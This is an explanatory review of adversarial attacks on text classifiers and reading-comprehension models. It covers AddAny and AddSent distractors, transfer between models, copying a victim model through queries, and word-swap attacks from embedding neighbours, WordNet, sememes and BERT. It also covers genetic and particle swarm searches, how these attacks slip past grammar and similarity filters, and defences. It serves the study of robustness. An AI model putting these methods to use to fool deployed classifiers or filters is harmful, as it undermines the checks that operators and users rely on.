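Other errors are harder to explain. For a question about which act sets the standard of sanity for members of the Scottish Parliament, the correct answer is the Mental Health Act of 2003. After the attack added "english our programs industry religion size ran maybe leave poor", the model answered "British Nationality Act 1981". That act appears in the original passage, so the added words changed the model's choice without supplying the wrong answer.

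### How the sequences look to a reader

Nothing in the search prevents a sequence from contradicting the correct answer. Jia and Liang read 100 randomly chosen cases in which AddAny had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found no contradictions. The same check on AddSent had found one. The sequences repeat many words of the question but do not form statements, so they can hardly give a second valid answer.

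The word sequences also look out of place at the end of an encyclopedia passage. In Morris and colleagues' terms, AddAny meets the constraint on meaning but violates those on grammar and suspicion. This matters little for testing whether a model understands what it reads, but it matters a great deal to an attacker whose text must get past a human editor or a program that looks for unnatural text.

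Jia and Liang did not measure how well people answer questions on AddAny passages because, they said, the attack needs too many queries to run with human readers in place of the victim model. The claim that people would not be misled therefore rests on the 100 checked cases and on the nature of the text.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker who cannot get scores from the victim could run AddAny on another model and hope that the resulting passages also fool the victim. Jia and Liang tested this for both attacks by giving the passages made against each system to the other three. In the table, each row names the system that the attack targeted, and each column gives the F1 of a system that read the passages.

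| Attack and target | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent, Match-LSTM single | 27.3 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| AddSent, Match-LSTM ensemble | 31.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| AddSent, BiDAF single | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| AddSent, BiDAF ensemble | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| AddAny, Match-LSTM single | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
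| AddAny, Match-LSTM ensemble | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| AddAny, BiDAF single | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| AddAny, BiDAF ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

AddSent's sentences also work well against models they were not made to attack. Mean F1 is 36.1 on those models and 31.3 on the targeted ones, so about nine tenths of the drop in F1 remains. AddAny's word sequences transfer less well. Mean F1 rises from 6.7 on the targeted models to 51.0 on the others, and little more than a third of the drop remains. The sequences made against the single Match-LSTM model reduce its F1 to 7.6, but the other three models still score between 54.1 and 60.9.

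AddSent uses the victim model's answers only to pick among a few finished sentences, so attacks on two different systems presumably often add the same sentence. AddAny uses one model's probabilities to choose every word, so the sequence can exploit quirks that other models do not share.

AddAny is therefore the stronger attack only when the attacker can query the victim. It does far more damage than AddSent to the model it targets, but AddAny sequences transferred to another model (51.0) do less damage than a random AddOneSent sentence (43.4).

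Sequences made against an ensemble transferred better than those made against a single model. When the target was BiDAF, the other three systems averaged 41.6 on sequences made against the ensemble and 55.1 on those made against the single model. This is probably because an ensemble combines several trained copies, so a sequence that exploits a quirk of one copy may not change the combined answer.

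### Searching on a copy of the victim

Nizar and Kobren compare AddAny's poor transfer to over-fitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. The search stops at the first sequence that makes the targeted model's top-ranked answer wrong. The correct answer may still be a close second, and a slightly different model may rank it first.

They tested a stricter stopping rule, which ends the search only when each of the model's k most probable answers has an F1 of 0. The victim was a BERT-base model, and they assumed that the attacker sees its answers but not its probabilities. To make a copy of the victim, they submitted passages with nonsense questions, such as "Where performance 04: drama. large looked?", and trained a second BERT-base model on the answers. The passages were either real Wikipedia paragraphs or random words. Copying took about 87,500 queries, the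 number of training questions in SQuAD, or about 88 for each of the 1,000 questions they attacked. They then ran the search on the copy and gave the resulting passages to the victim, whose F1 on the original passages was 89.9.

| Passages used for copying | Search stops when | F1 of the copy | F1 of the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | best answer is wrong | 9.7 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | k best answers are wrong | 10.9 | 42.4 |
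| Random words | best answer is wrong | 3.7 | 76.1 |
| Random words | k best answers are wrong | 3.6 | 52.2 |

The stricter rule makes almost no difference on the copy but lowers the victim's F1 by another 24 to 26 points. This supports the over-fitting explanation, since the model, the passages and the kind of word sequence are the same and only the stopping rule differs. AddSent, without corrections by crowdworkers, reduced the same victim's F1 to 53.2. AddAny lowered it less than AddSent did with the ordinary rule, but by 11 points more with the stricter rule and the better copy.

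The two attacks also fail on different questions. When an attacker could use either one on each question, the victim's F1 fell to 31.9. Nizar and Kobren tried the sequences at both the beginning and the end of the passage. The overall scores were similar, but on some questions only one position worked.

### Stored sequences and new searches

Robustness tests often reuse AddAny passages from an earlier experiment, because running a new search for every model is slow. In *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested models on Jia and Liang's set of 1,000 AddAny questions. BERT-base scored 47.8, BERT-large 60.4 and ERNIE 2.0, a pretrained model from Baidu, 68.2. All three models are newer than the attack, so these are presumably transfer results.

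Liu and colleagues also studied retraining, using word sequences that their own method generates with gradient access. The method inserts ten adjustable embeddings into a passage, each a weighted mixture of real words' embeddings, and changes the weights until the model is likely to answer wrongly. It then takes the word with the largest weight at each position, adds the altered passages to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. They compared this with training on AddSentDiverse, the grammatical distractors of Wang and Bansal. They also added a test set, AddAnyExtend, made with their own version of AddAny, which can also use words from the passage and a wider range of common words. The table gives the F1 of BERT-base.

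| Training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddAny | AddAnyExtend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 88.4 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 52.8 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 88.3 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 61.2 |
| With generated word sequences | 87.9 | 57.2 | 83.5 | 70.7 |
| With both | 87.8 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 70.0 |

Training on grammatical distractors raised the AddAny score by 37 points, although the training data contained no gibberish. It raised the AddAnyExtend score by only 8 points. The model had probably learned to give less weight to text that repeats the question, which helps less when the added words come from elsewhere. Training on generated sequences also helped little against grammatical distractors, raising the AddSent score by only 7 points. The benefit also depended on the model. Training on AddSentDiverse did not improve the AddAny score of QANet, an older system without pretraining. Its score went from 54.8 to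 54.3.

All these scores come from fixed test sets, and Liu and colleagues did not run a new AddAny search against the retrained models. Such a search could give much lower scores. BERT-base without special training scored 47.8 on the stored sequences, but 5.9 when Nizar and Kobren searched for new sequences against the model itself.

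## Replacement words from embedding neighbours

Word-swap attacks change words in the text instead of adding to it, so they need a list of candidate replacements for each word. The genetic attack and TextFooler both build this list from the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding. The search then picks the candidates that mislead the model, so a poor synonym on the list can easily end up in the altered text.

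### Counter-fitting

Ordinary embeddings such as GloVe are a poor source of synonyms, because opposites occur in similar contexts and so end up close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attacker who replaced "expensive" with "inexpensive" could reverse the meaning of a review.

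Mrkšić and colleagues wanted to stop dialogue systems from confusing cheap restaurants with expensive ones. Their method, counter-fitting, takes finished word vectors and moves them according to lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The method then minimises the sum of three costs, where d′ is the distance after the move and max(0, …) means that a pair costs nothing once it satisfies its rule:

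- **Push antonyms apart:** Σ max(0, 1 − d′), summed over all antonym pairs. The cost disappears once the two vectors are at least perpendicular.
- **Pull synonyms together:** Σ max(0, d′ − 0), summed over all synonym pairs. The cost disappears only when the two vectors point the same way.
- **Keep the rest in place:** Σ max(0, d′ − d), summed over all pairs that were within 0.2 of each other originally. A pair adds to this cost only if it drifts further apart.

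At a distance of 0.3, for example, an antonym pair incurs a penalty of 0.7 and a synonym pair incurs a penalty of 0.3. Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight. They used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The pairs came from a large paraphrase database and from WordNet, which supplied only antonyms. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

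After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The vectors also match people's judgements of similarity more closely. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that annotators ranked by similarity of meaning, GloVe's rank correlation with their ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Individual annotators averaged 0.78.

The new neighbours are still not all synonyms. "Afford" is a verb, and the list for "British" includes "London" and "BBC". The third term probably contributes to this, because it preserves every close association in the original vectors, including those between merely related words. Only the antonym list pushes words apart.

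### Distance limits

An attack usually takes a fixed number of nearest neighbours and drops any that lie beyond a set limit. Some papers state the limit as a straight-line (Euclidean) distance and others as a cosine. Morris and colleagues show that the two are interchangeable if all vectors have length 1, as is usual for counter-fitted embeddings:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² − 2u·v + ‖v‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

A distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, since 0.25 = 2(1 − 0.875). A *squared* distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.75.

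This difference probably explains why papers disagree about the genetic attack's cosine limit. Alzantot and colleagues describe using up to eight neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which means a cosine of at least 0.875. Morris and colleagues give the minimum cosine as 0.75, which corresponds to a squared distance of 0.5. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) also lists the limit as a mean squared error of 0.5, which Morris and colleagues treat as another name for squared distance.

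Papers also disagree on the minimum cosine similarity that TextFooler requires, and a difference in units cannot explain the discrepancy. Jin and colleagues report using up to 50 neighbours with a similarity above 0.7, whereas Morris and colleagues and Chiang and Lee both give the minimum as 0.5.

| Attack and source of the figure | Minimum cosine | Maximum distance | Maximum angle |
|---|---|---|---|
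| Genetic attack, Alzantot and colleagues | 0.875 | 0.50 | 29° |
| Genetic attack, Morris and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 41° |
| TextFooler, Jin and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.77 | 46° |
| TextFooler, Morris and colleagues | 0.50 | 1.00 | 60° |

TextFooler accepts more distant words than the genetic attack, whichever figures are right. Both attacks set looser limits than human judgement suggests. Morris and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They used the answers to choose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9.

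Looser limits make an attack more successful but less faithful to the original text. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, measured this with the genetic attack on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Relaxing the limits raised the success rate against BERT from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful alterations that human annotators judged to have kept the correct label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

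### One word and its neighbours

Chiang and Lee list the neighbours of several words from a news item headed "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of "team" include "squad" and "group", which are reasonable replacements, but also "computer", "appliance", "chore", "panels", "remit" and the Spanish word "grupo".

TextFooler replaced "team" with "remit" in a headline, which became "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight". In the sentence below it, "a second team of rocketeers", it replaced "team" with "squad". The list of candidates included "squad", a good replacement, both times, but nothing in the attack favoured it in the headline if "remit" misled the classifier more.

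Several kinds of fault recur in the published examples:

- **Wrong sense.** Jin and colleagues report that "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Evidence can show or testify to something, but a person showing money does neither.
- **Wrong part of speech.** "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".
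- **Changed names.** "Melrose place", the title of a television series, became "melrose spot". In a news item about painkillers, TextFooler moved arthritis patients from Singapore to Malaysia and gave them bursitis.
- **Reversed meaning.** In examples that Morris and colleagues collected, a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and a question about why something is "impossible" became one about why it is "conceivable".

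The last example shows a limit of counter-fitting. The method separates the antonym pairs on its lists, but the lists can omit pairs with opposite meanings.

How much a swap that changes meaning matters depends on the task. A swap that moves patients to Malaysia makes a news item false but probably doesn't change its topic. In natural language inference, even a mild change can alter the correct label. Jin and colleagues give the example of the premise "a kid with red hat is running", which entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". If "kid" in the hypothesis becomes "girl", the premise no longer entails it, and a model that changes its answer from entailment to neutral is right.

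### What the filters remove and miss

Both attacks filter the neighbours before using them. The genetic attack puts each of the eight candidates into the sentence, ranks the results with a language model and keeps the four most plausible words. This removes words that clearly don't fit the context. But the ranking is relative, so if all eight are poor, the best four still pass. The filter also doesn't check meaning, so a word that fits the sentence but has the wrong meaning can pass. It misses some grammatical errors too. In one published example, "the one part I considered slightly funny" became "the one part I regarded slightly funny", which is missing "as" after "regarded".

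TextFooler first removes candidates whose part of speech differs from the original word's. According to Chiang and Lee, the version they studied lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which allows swaps such as "biking" to "motorcycle". Jin and colleagues describe a stricter rule, but they note that "biking" can also be a noun, so a tagging program may still accept this swap.

TextFooler also uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare the altered sentence with the original, which filters out some of the worst candidates. Without this filter, the attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise" and "very expressive" to "very diction"; with it, "very expressive" became "very affective". The filter doesn't hinder the attack much. BERT's accuracy after the attack was 11.5% with the filter and 6.2% without it on MR, and 13.6% and 11.2% on IMDB.

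Chiang and Lee tested why sentence-similarity checks accept so many bad replacements. They took news texts that TextFooler had altered and replaced between one and ten of the words it had changed with one type of substitute, such as synonyms, antonyms or random words. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the average score stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Sentences that share most of their words get similar vectors, whatever the remaining words mean. The scores for good and bad replacements overlapped so much that no single cut-off could separate them, and other sentence encoders had a similar problem.

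TextFooler checks each new version against the original text, but according to Chiang and Lee, BAE, an attack that takes its candidates from BERT, checks only against the version before the latest swap. Small changes can then add up to a large one without any single step failing the check.

A stricter limit on word distance doesn't solve the problem either. Chiang and Lee measured how well cosine similarity in the counter-fitted space separates true synonyms, which match the word's sense in the sentence, from other types of replacement. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

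| Replacement to tell apart from a true synonym | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym of the word in another sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

The minimum cosine works well for excluding antonyms and unrelated words. It does little to exclude synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, because the embedding has only one vector per spelling, so all senses of "show" share one. Other forms of the same word tend to lie closer than true synonyms, so raising the minimum favours swaps such as "market" to "marketed".

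Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler can still produce ungrammatical text. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between word vectors and 0.98 between sentence vectors, and it checks grammar with LanguageTool, yet it changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted". To measure how many errors LanguageTool misses, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. It reported none in a sentence that began "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal".

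The limit on word distance blocks more alterations than either of the other two constraints in the stricter attack. The table shows the attack's success rate against BERT when Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time.

| Constraint removed | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| Word distance | 52.9% | 87.1% | 69.8% |
| Sentence similarity | 28.7% | 45.0% | 31.2% |
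| Grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% | 9.0% |

### Candidates from other sources

Replacing words with WordNet synonyms instead of embedding neighbours can still change a sentence's meaning, even though people compiled the synonym lists. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS, a word-swap attack from 2019, merges these lists and doesn't filter the candidates for meaning or grammar. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym in that sense. "Urge" and "advocate" belong to a different sense, as in "The travel agent recommends not to travel", but PWWS treats all three as candidates.

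Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news texts that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier. They used a program to identify the sense of each original word, then checked the replacement against WordNet. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. An appendix to the paper gives 16.2% and 73.2%, with a further 6.7% that were neither synonyms nor other forms of the original word. By either count, most replacements were synonyms in a different sense. In one text, "around the world" became "around the cosmos", and a politician's blood, which a scientist had analysed, became his "lineage".

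Zang and colleagues instead use sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. HowNet, a hand-built dictionary, describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes. One word may replace another if they have the same part of speech and at least one sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. This rule gives many more candidates than the other sources. The success rates below are for BERT on SST-2, with the same greedy search in every row.

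| Source of candidates | Candidates per word | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding and language model | 3.27 | 56.2% |
| WordNet | 3.08 | 64.6% |
| Sememes | 10.97 | 74.8% |

Words with identical sememes often name different members of the same category. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", the embedding neighbours included "tart", "cake" and "shoemaker", while WordNet had no substitutes. The sememe method produced more than 60, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate. They fit the sentence and don't change its sentiment, but they do change which dish she breaks, so a task that depends on facts would need a narrower list.

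A third option, used by BAE and BERT-Attack, is a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words. An attack can hide the original word and use the model's predictions for the gap, or leave the word in place and use the alternatives to which the model assigns high probability. Either way, the predictions depend on the rest of the sentence, whereas a word's embedding neighbours are the same in every context.

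The guesses fit the context but may not mean the same as the missing word. When Chiang and Lee hid "private" in the headline about the space team, BERT's suggestions included "google", "facebook", "baltimore" and "donald". When they left the word in place, the suggestions included "personal" and "independent", but also its opposite, "public".

### How many of the candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee also counted how many true synonyms these lists contain. They used 5,885 news texts that TextFooler had altered to fool a BERT classifier. For each word the attack had replaced, they generated 30 candidates with each of three methods and classified them by their relation to the original word in WordNet. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type, out of 30.

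| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted embedding | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

The counter-fitted embedding did best, but only about one in 25 of its candidates was a synonym in any sense. Its candidates included no antonyms, so counter-fitting worked as intended, at least for the antonyms that WordNet lists.

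TextFooler's filters and search did little to favour true synonyms over the other candidates. Of 49,510 swaps against BERT, 0.8% were synonyms in the right sense, 3.3% were synonyms in another sense and 5.0% were other forms of the same word. The remaining 90.9% were none of these, almost the same share as in the 30-word candidate lists (90.7%). The share was similar for other types of neural network, ranging from 90.9% to 92.5% across four victim models.

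These figures probably overstate the number of bad replacements. Chiang and Lee require a valid replacement to be at least a WordNet synonym of the original word, but WordNet's synonym lists are short. WordNet has no synonym for "pie", so their test would reject "tart" along with "shoemaker". They did not ask people to judge the replacements in the last category, so the test doesn't show how many of them a reader would accept.

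## Genetic search over word replacements

An attacker with a list of candidates for each word has to find a combination of swaps that changes the model's answer. A 100-word text with eight candidates per word has 9¹⁰⁰ − 1 altered versions, or about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵. Limiting the attacker to 20 changed words still leaves about 6 × 10³⁸. Real texts usually allow fewer, because many words have no close neighbour. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) counted the variants of IMDB reviews under similar rules and found a median of 10³¹ and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

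Testing each candidate on its own would take only 800 queries, but it could miss effective combinations. In a neural network, the effect of one swap can depend on the others, so two swaps that do little separately may change the answer together. A genetic algorithm looks for such combinations by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of partial solutions, gives the better ones more offspring and adds random changes. Alzantot and colleagues applied this method to word swaps.

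### How the attack works

The attacker first chooses a wanted label, the wrong answer that the model should give. For a negative review, this is "positive". A routine named Perturb then changes one word of a text:

1. It picks a word at random. Words with more neighbours have a higher chance, and common articles and prepositions have none.
2. It takes up to eight neighbours of this word from the counter-fitted embedding, and a language model keeps the four that fit the context best.
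3. It puts each of the four into the text, submits the results to the victim model and keeps the word that gives the wanted label the highest probability.

The main search uses Perturb to create and change a population of 60 texts:

1. The program applies Perturb to the original text 60 times. This gives 60 texts with one changed word each.
2. It submits every text to the victim model. The probability of the wanted label is the text's fitness.
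3. If the model gives the fittest text the wanted label, the search stops and returns that text.
4. Otherwise, the fittest text enters the next generation unchanged. For each of the other 59 places, the program draws two parents from the current generation, with chances proportional to their fitness.
5. Crossover combines the parents into a child. At each position, the child takes the word of one parent or the other at random.
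6. Mutation applies Perturb to the child. When the new generation is complete, the program returns to step 2.

The attack fails if it has not succeeded after 20 generations, or if the text it finds has too many changed words.

### One generation with invented numbers

Suppose the review is "The plot was dull and the terrible acting made the whole film feel far too long". A classifier assigns it a 0.05 probability of being positive, and the attacker wants the label "positive". The probabilities here are invented, and the population has four texts instead of 60.

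| Text | Swap | Probability of "positive" | Chance of selection per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "dull" to "drab" | 0.10 | 25% |
| B | "plot" to "storyline" | 0.08 | 20% |
| C | "terrible" to "horrific" | 0.20 | 50% |
| D | "whole" to "entire" | 0.02 | 5% |

The four probabilities add up to 0.40, so text C has a chance of 0.20/0.40, or 50%, each time the program draws a parent. No text has reached 0.5, so the classifier still rates all of them as negative. C is the fittest and goes into the next generation unchanged.

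For the first child, the program draws A and C. They differ at two positions, so the child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both "drab" and "horrific". Suppose it inherits both, which raises the probability to 0.34. Perturb then picks "film", tests four replacements and keeps "picture": "movie" gives 0.37, "flick" 0.31, "cinema" 0.42 and "picture" 0.55. The review now reads "The plot was drab and the horrific acting made the whole picture feel far too long". The classifier rates it as positive at the next check, and the search ends with three of 16 words changed, or 19%.

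The child could also have inherited neither swap, which would have restored the original text. Crossover can therefore remove swaps as well as combine them, which matters because the attack also has to keep the number of changed words low.

Both selection and Perturb depend on these probabilities, so a genetic attack with label-only access needs some other measure of progress.

### The cost in queries

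With these settings, the attack makes at most about 6,000 queries per text. Each generation has 60 variants of the text, and each variant takes up to four queries to test candidate words and one to measure fitness. That makes 300 queries per generation and 6,000 over 20 generations. AddAny's maximum is similar, about 5,400 queries for a ten-word question. The genetic attack's maximum does not grow with the length of the text, because Perturb tests candidates for only one word at a time.

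Successful searches took Alzantot and colleagues 43.5 seconds per film review and 5 seconds per SNLI sentence pair on one graphics card.

### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

On IMDB, Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word. On SNLI, they attacked a simpler network that adds up the embeddings of the words in each sentence. The models had accuracies of 90% and 83%, respectively. The attacks used 1,000 reviews, limited to 100 words each, and 500 sentence pairs. In the sentence pairs, they changed only the hypothesis and tried to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse.

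| Attack | Success rate | Words changed on average | Most words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic search | 97% | 14.7% | 20% |
| IMDB, Perturb alone | 52% | 19% | 20% |
| SNLI, genetic search | 70% | 23% | 25% |

In one negative review, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and "kids" to "youngsters", and replaced two other words. The model's rating changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with about 60%. In the sentence pair about a runner who strives for the finish line, replacing one word, "runner", with "racer" changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction. Its confidence in the new answer was only 43%, but this was the highest of the three labels.

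The second row of the table is the baseline, which applies Perturb repeatedly to a single text, without a population or crossover. On SNLI, it never succeeded within the limit on changed words, so Alzantot and colleagues left it out. They take the gap between 97% and 52% as evidence for population-based search. But the baseline is weak because Perturb picks the position at random, so it can use up its allowed changes on words that hardly affect the model. A search that compared all positions would avoid this.

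### How people judged the altered reviews

Twenty volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also compared 100 altered reviews with the originals and rated each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), giving an average of 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues describe the perceived difference as small, but the average is not far below the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Most volunteers evidently saw that the texts differed but still recognised the sentiment.

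The study doesn't report how often the volunteers would have agreed with the labels of unaltered reviews. Zang and colleagues did measure agreement on unaltered text when they tested the genetic attack on film-review sentences from SST-2. Crowdworkers agreed with the labels of 90.0% of the original sentences, 74.5% of those altered to fool BERT and 65.5% of those altered to fool an LSTM. Their ratings of how natural the sentences sounded fell only slightly, from 2.30 to about 2.2 on a scale of 1 to 3.

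Text length probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. A 100-word review usually expresses its verdict several times, so a reader can ignore one bad synonym. An SST-2 sentence averages 17 words, and its verdict may depend entirely on one swapped adjective. The 92.3% figure therefore shows that people can still judge long altered reviews, but it is weak evidence about shorter texts.

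### Training on altered reviews

Alzantot and colleagues also tested a defence. They ran the attack on the IMDB training set, added 1,000 altered reviews to the 25,000 originals and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set. They concluded that the attack generates very diverse changes.

The experiment was also small. The altered reviews made up about 4% of the training data, and each was one of perhaps 10³¹ possible variants of a review. Zang and colleagues added a larger share of altered texts, equal to 10% of the SST-2 training set, and got small improvements. Training on texts from the genetic attack reduced that attack's success rate against an LSTM by 2.6 percentage points, from 67.7%. Texts from their own attack were more useful for training, especially after they removed the ones whose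 correct label had changed. These lowered the genetic attack's success rate by 5.1 points.

Jia and colleagues used many more altered texts, adding four variants of every training review, but they chose the word swaps at random instead of using an attack to find them. With this training, the accuracy of their IMDB models under a genetic attack rose from 7–10% to 33–35%.

### Particle swarm search

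Zang and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocks of birds. It also starts with 60 texts that each have one changed word. The program keeps the same 60 texts and moves them through the search space, rather than producing children from parents. It records the best version each text has reached so far and the best version any text has reached.

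In each round, a text may move towards its own best version and then towards the overall best. It moves by copying some of the words that differ between the two versions. Each position has a velocity, a number that sets the chance of copying the word there. Over 20 rounds, the probability of moving towards a text's own best version falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the probability of moving towards the overall best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The search therefore tries different combinations at first and later concentrates around the most successful one.

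Each text can also receive a random swap, with a probability of

max(0, 1 − 2m)

where m is the share of words already changed. A text with 10% of its words changed has an 80% chance of another swap, and a text with half of its words changed has none. The genetic attack has no such brake and applies Perturb to every child.

The table compares the success rates of three search methods when all take their candidate replacements from WordNet. The greedy search, from PWWS, ranks words by their influence and replaces them one after another.

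| Victim and dataset | Greedy | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 87.2% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 73.3% | 73.0% | 79.2% |
| LSTM, SNLI | 57.7% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| BERT, IMDB | 73.0% | 92.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| BERT, SNLI | 52.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% |

Particle swarm search did best in all six cases. The genetic search did much better than the greedy one against BERT on long reviews, but worse against the LSTM on SNLI. The paper also gives results for other candidate sources, but two rows of that table contain the same six numbers for different combinations of source and search, presumably because of a copying error. The WordNet rows don't have this problem.

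### Search methods on equal terms

*Searching for a Search Method* tested the claims for complex search methods more strictly. It gave every method the same candidates and constraints, and counted the queries each one made. The methods attacked BERT and an LSTM on the MR, SNLI and Yelp datasets. Yelp contains business reviews, which are usually much longer than the texts in the other two.

The benchmark's greedy search is more thorough than Alzantot and colleagues' baseline. It tests every allowed swap at every position, applies the best one and repeats the process on the resulting text. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best texts after each step instead of one. Another method, which TextFooler also uses, needs less computation because it ranks the words once and replaces them in that order. The table gives results for BERT with candidates from the counter-fitted embedding.

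| Search method | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | MR: success | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 17.0% | 29 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

On Yelp, the genetic search needed six times as many queries as the greedy search and succeeded slightly less often. It beat beam search in only one of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate source, and used more queries in 11. Particle swarm search succeeded as often as beam search or slightly more often, with a success rate 1.2% higher on average, but needed about six times as many queries.

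This result seems to conflict with the 97% and 52% that Alzantot and colleagues reported, probably because the two studies compared genetic search with different simple methods. A greedy search that picks positions at random does poorly, but one that compares all positions leaves little for a genetic search to improve. *Searching for a Search Method* suggests this may be because swaps against BERT have diminishing returns, so a swap rarely becomes much more valuable in combination with others. Mathematicians call such problems submodular, and greedy methods tend to do well on them. If this is right, the interactions between swaps that a genetic algorithm is supposed to exploit are fairly weak in practice.

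The source of candidates affected success rates much more than the search method did. On MR, the success rates for embedding candidates ranged from 17.0% to 21.8%, while the genetic search reached 80.0% with candidates from shared sememes. The benchmark required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between embedding neighbours but applied no such check to the sememe candidates. The low rates in the table are therefore due more to strict rules about acceptable synonyms than to weak searches. Morris and colleagues made a related point when they compared the genetic attack with TextFooler under equal constraints.

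*Searching for a Search Method* recommends beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking methods for longer texts. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of queries for greedy and beam search, because they test twice as many positions in each step and may need twice as many steps. The number only doubles for a ranking method.

### A genetic attack from 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, a genetic attack that chooses candidate words by context, whereas the original attack looks for neighbours of the replaced word. To mutate a text, GAversary hides one word and estimates an embedding for the gap from up to four words on each side. It then finds the words closest to this estimate and keeps the one that most helps to fool the victim model.

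GAversary also starts with larger changes, making up to five swaps in each first-generation text instead of one. Fitness depends on the gap between the model's scores for the correct and the wrong label. Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE, which takes its candidate replacements from BERT, and with A2T, which uses gradients to rank the words. The attacked model in the table is BERT.

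| Measure | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR: accuracy after attack (84.2% before) | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| MR: words changed | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| MR: queries | 63 | 18 | 133 |
| AG News: accuracy after attack (95.1% before) | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| AG News: words changed | 7.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |

The accuracies on MR correspond to success rates of about 77% for GAversary and 57% for BAE. GAversary succeeded on only 23% of the AG News texts. A news item usually contains many words that indicate its topic, so a few swaps are less likely to hide it.

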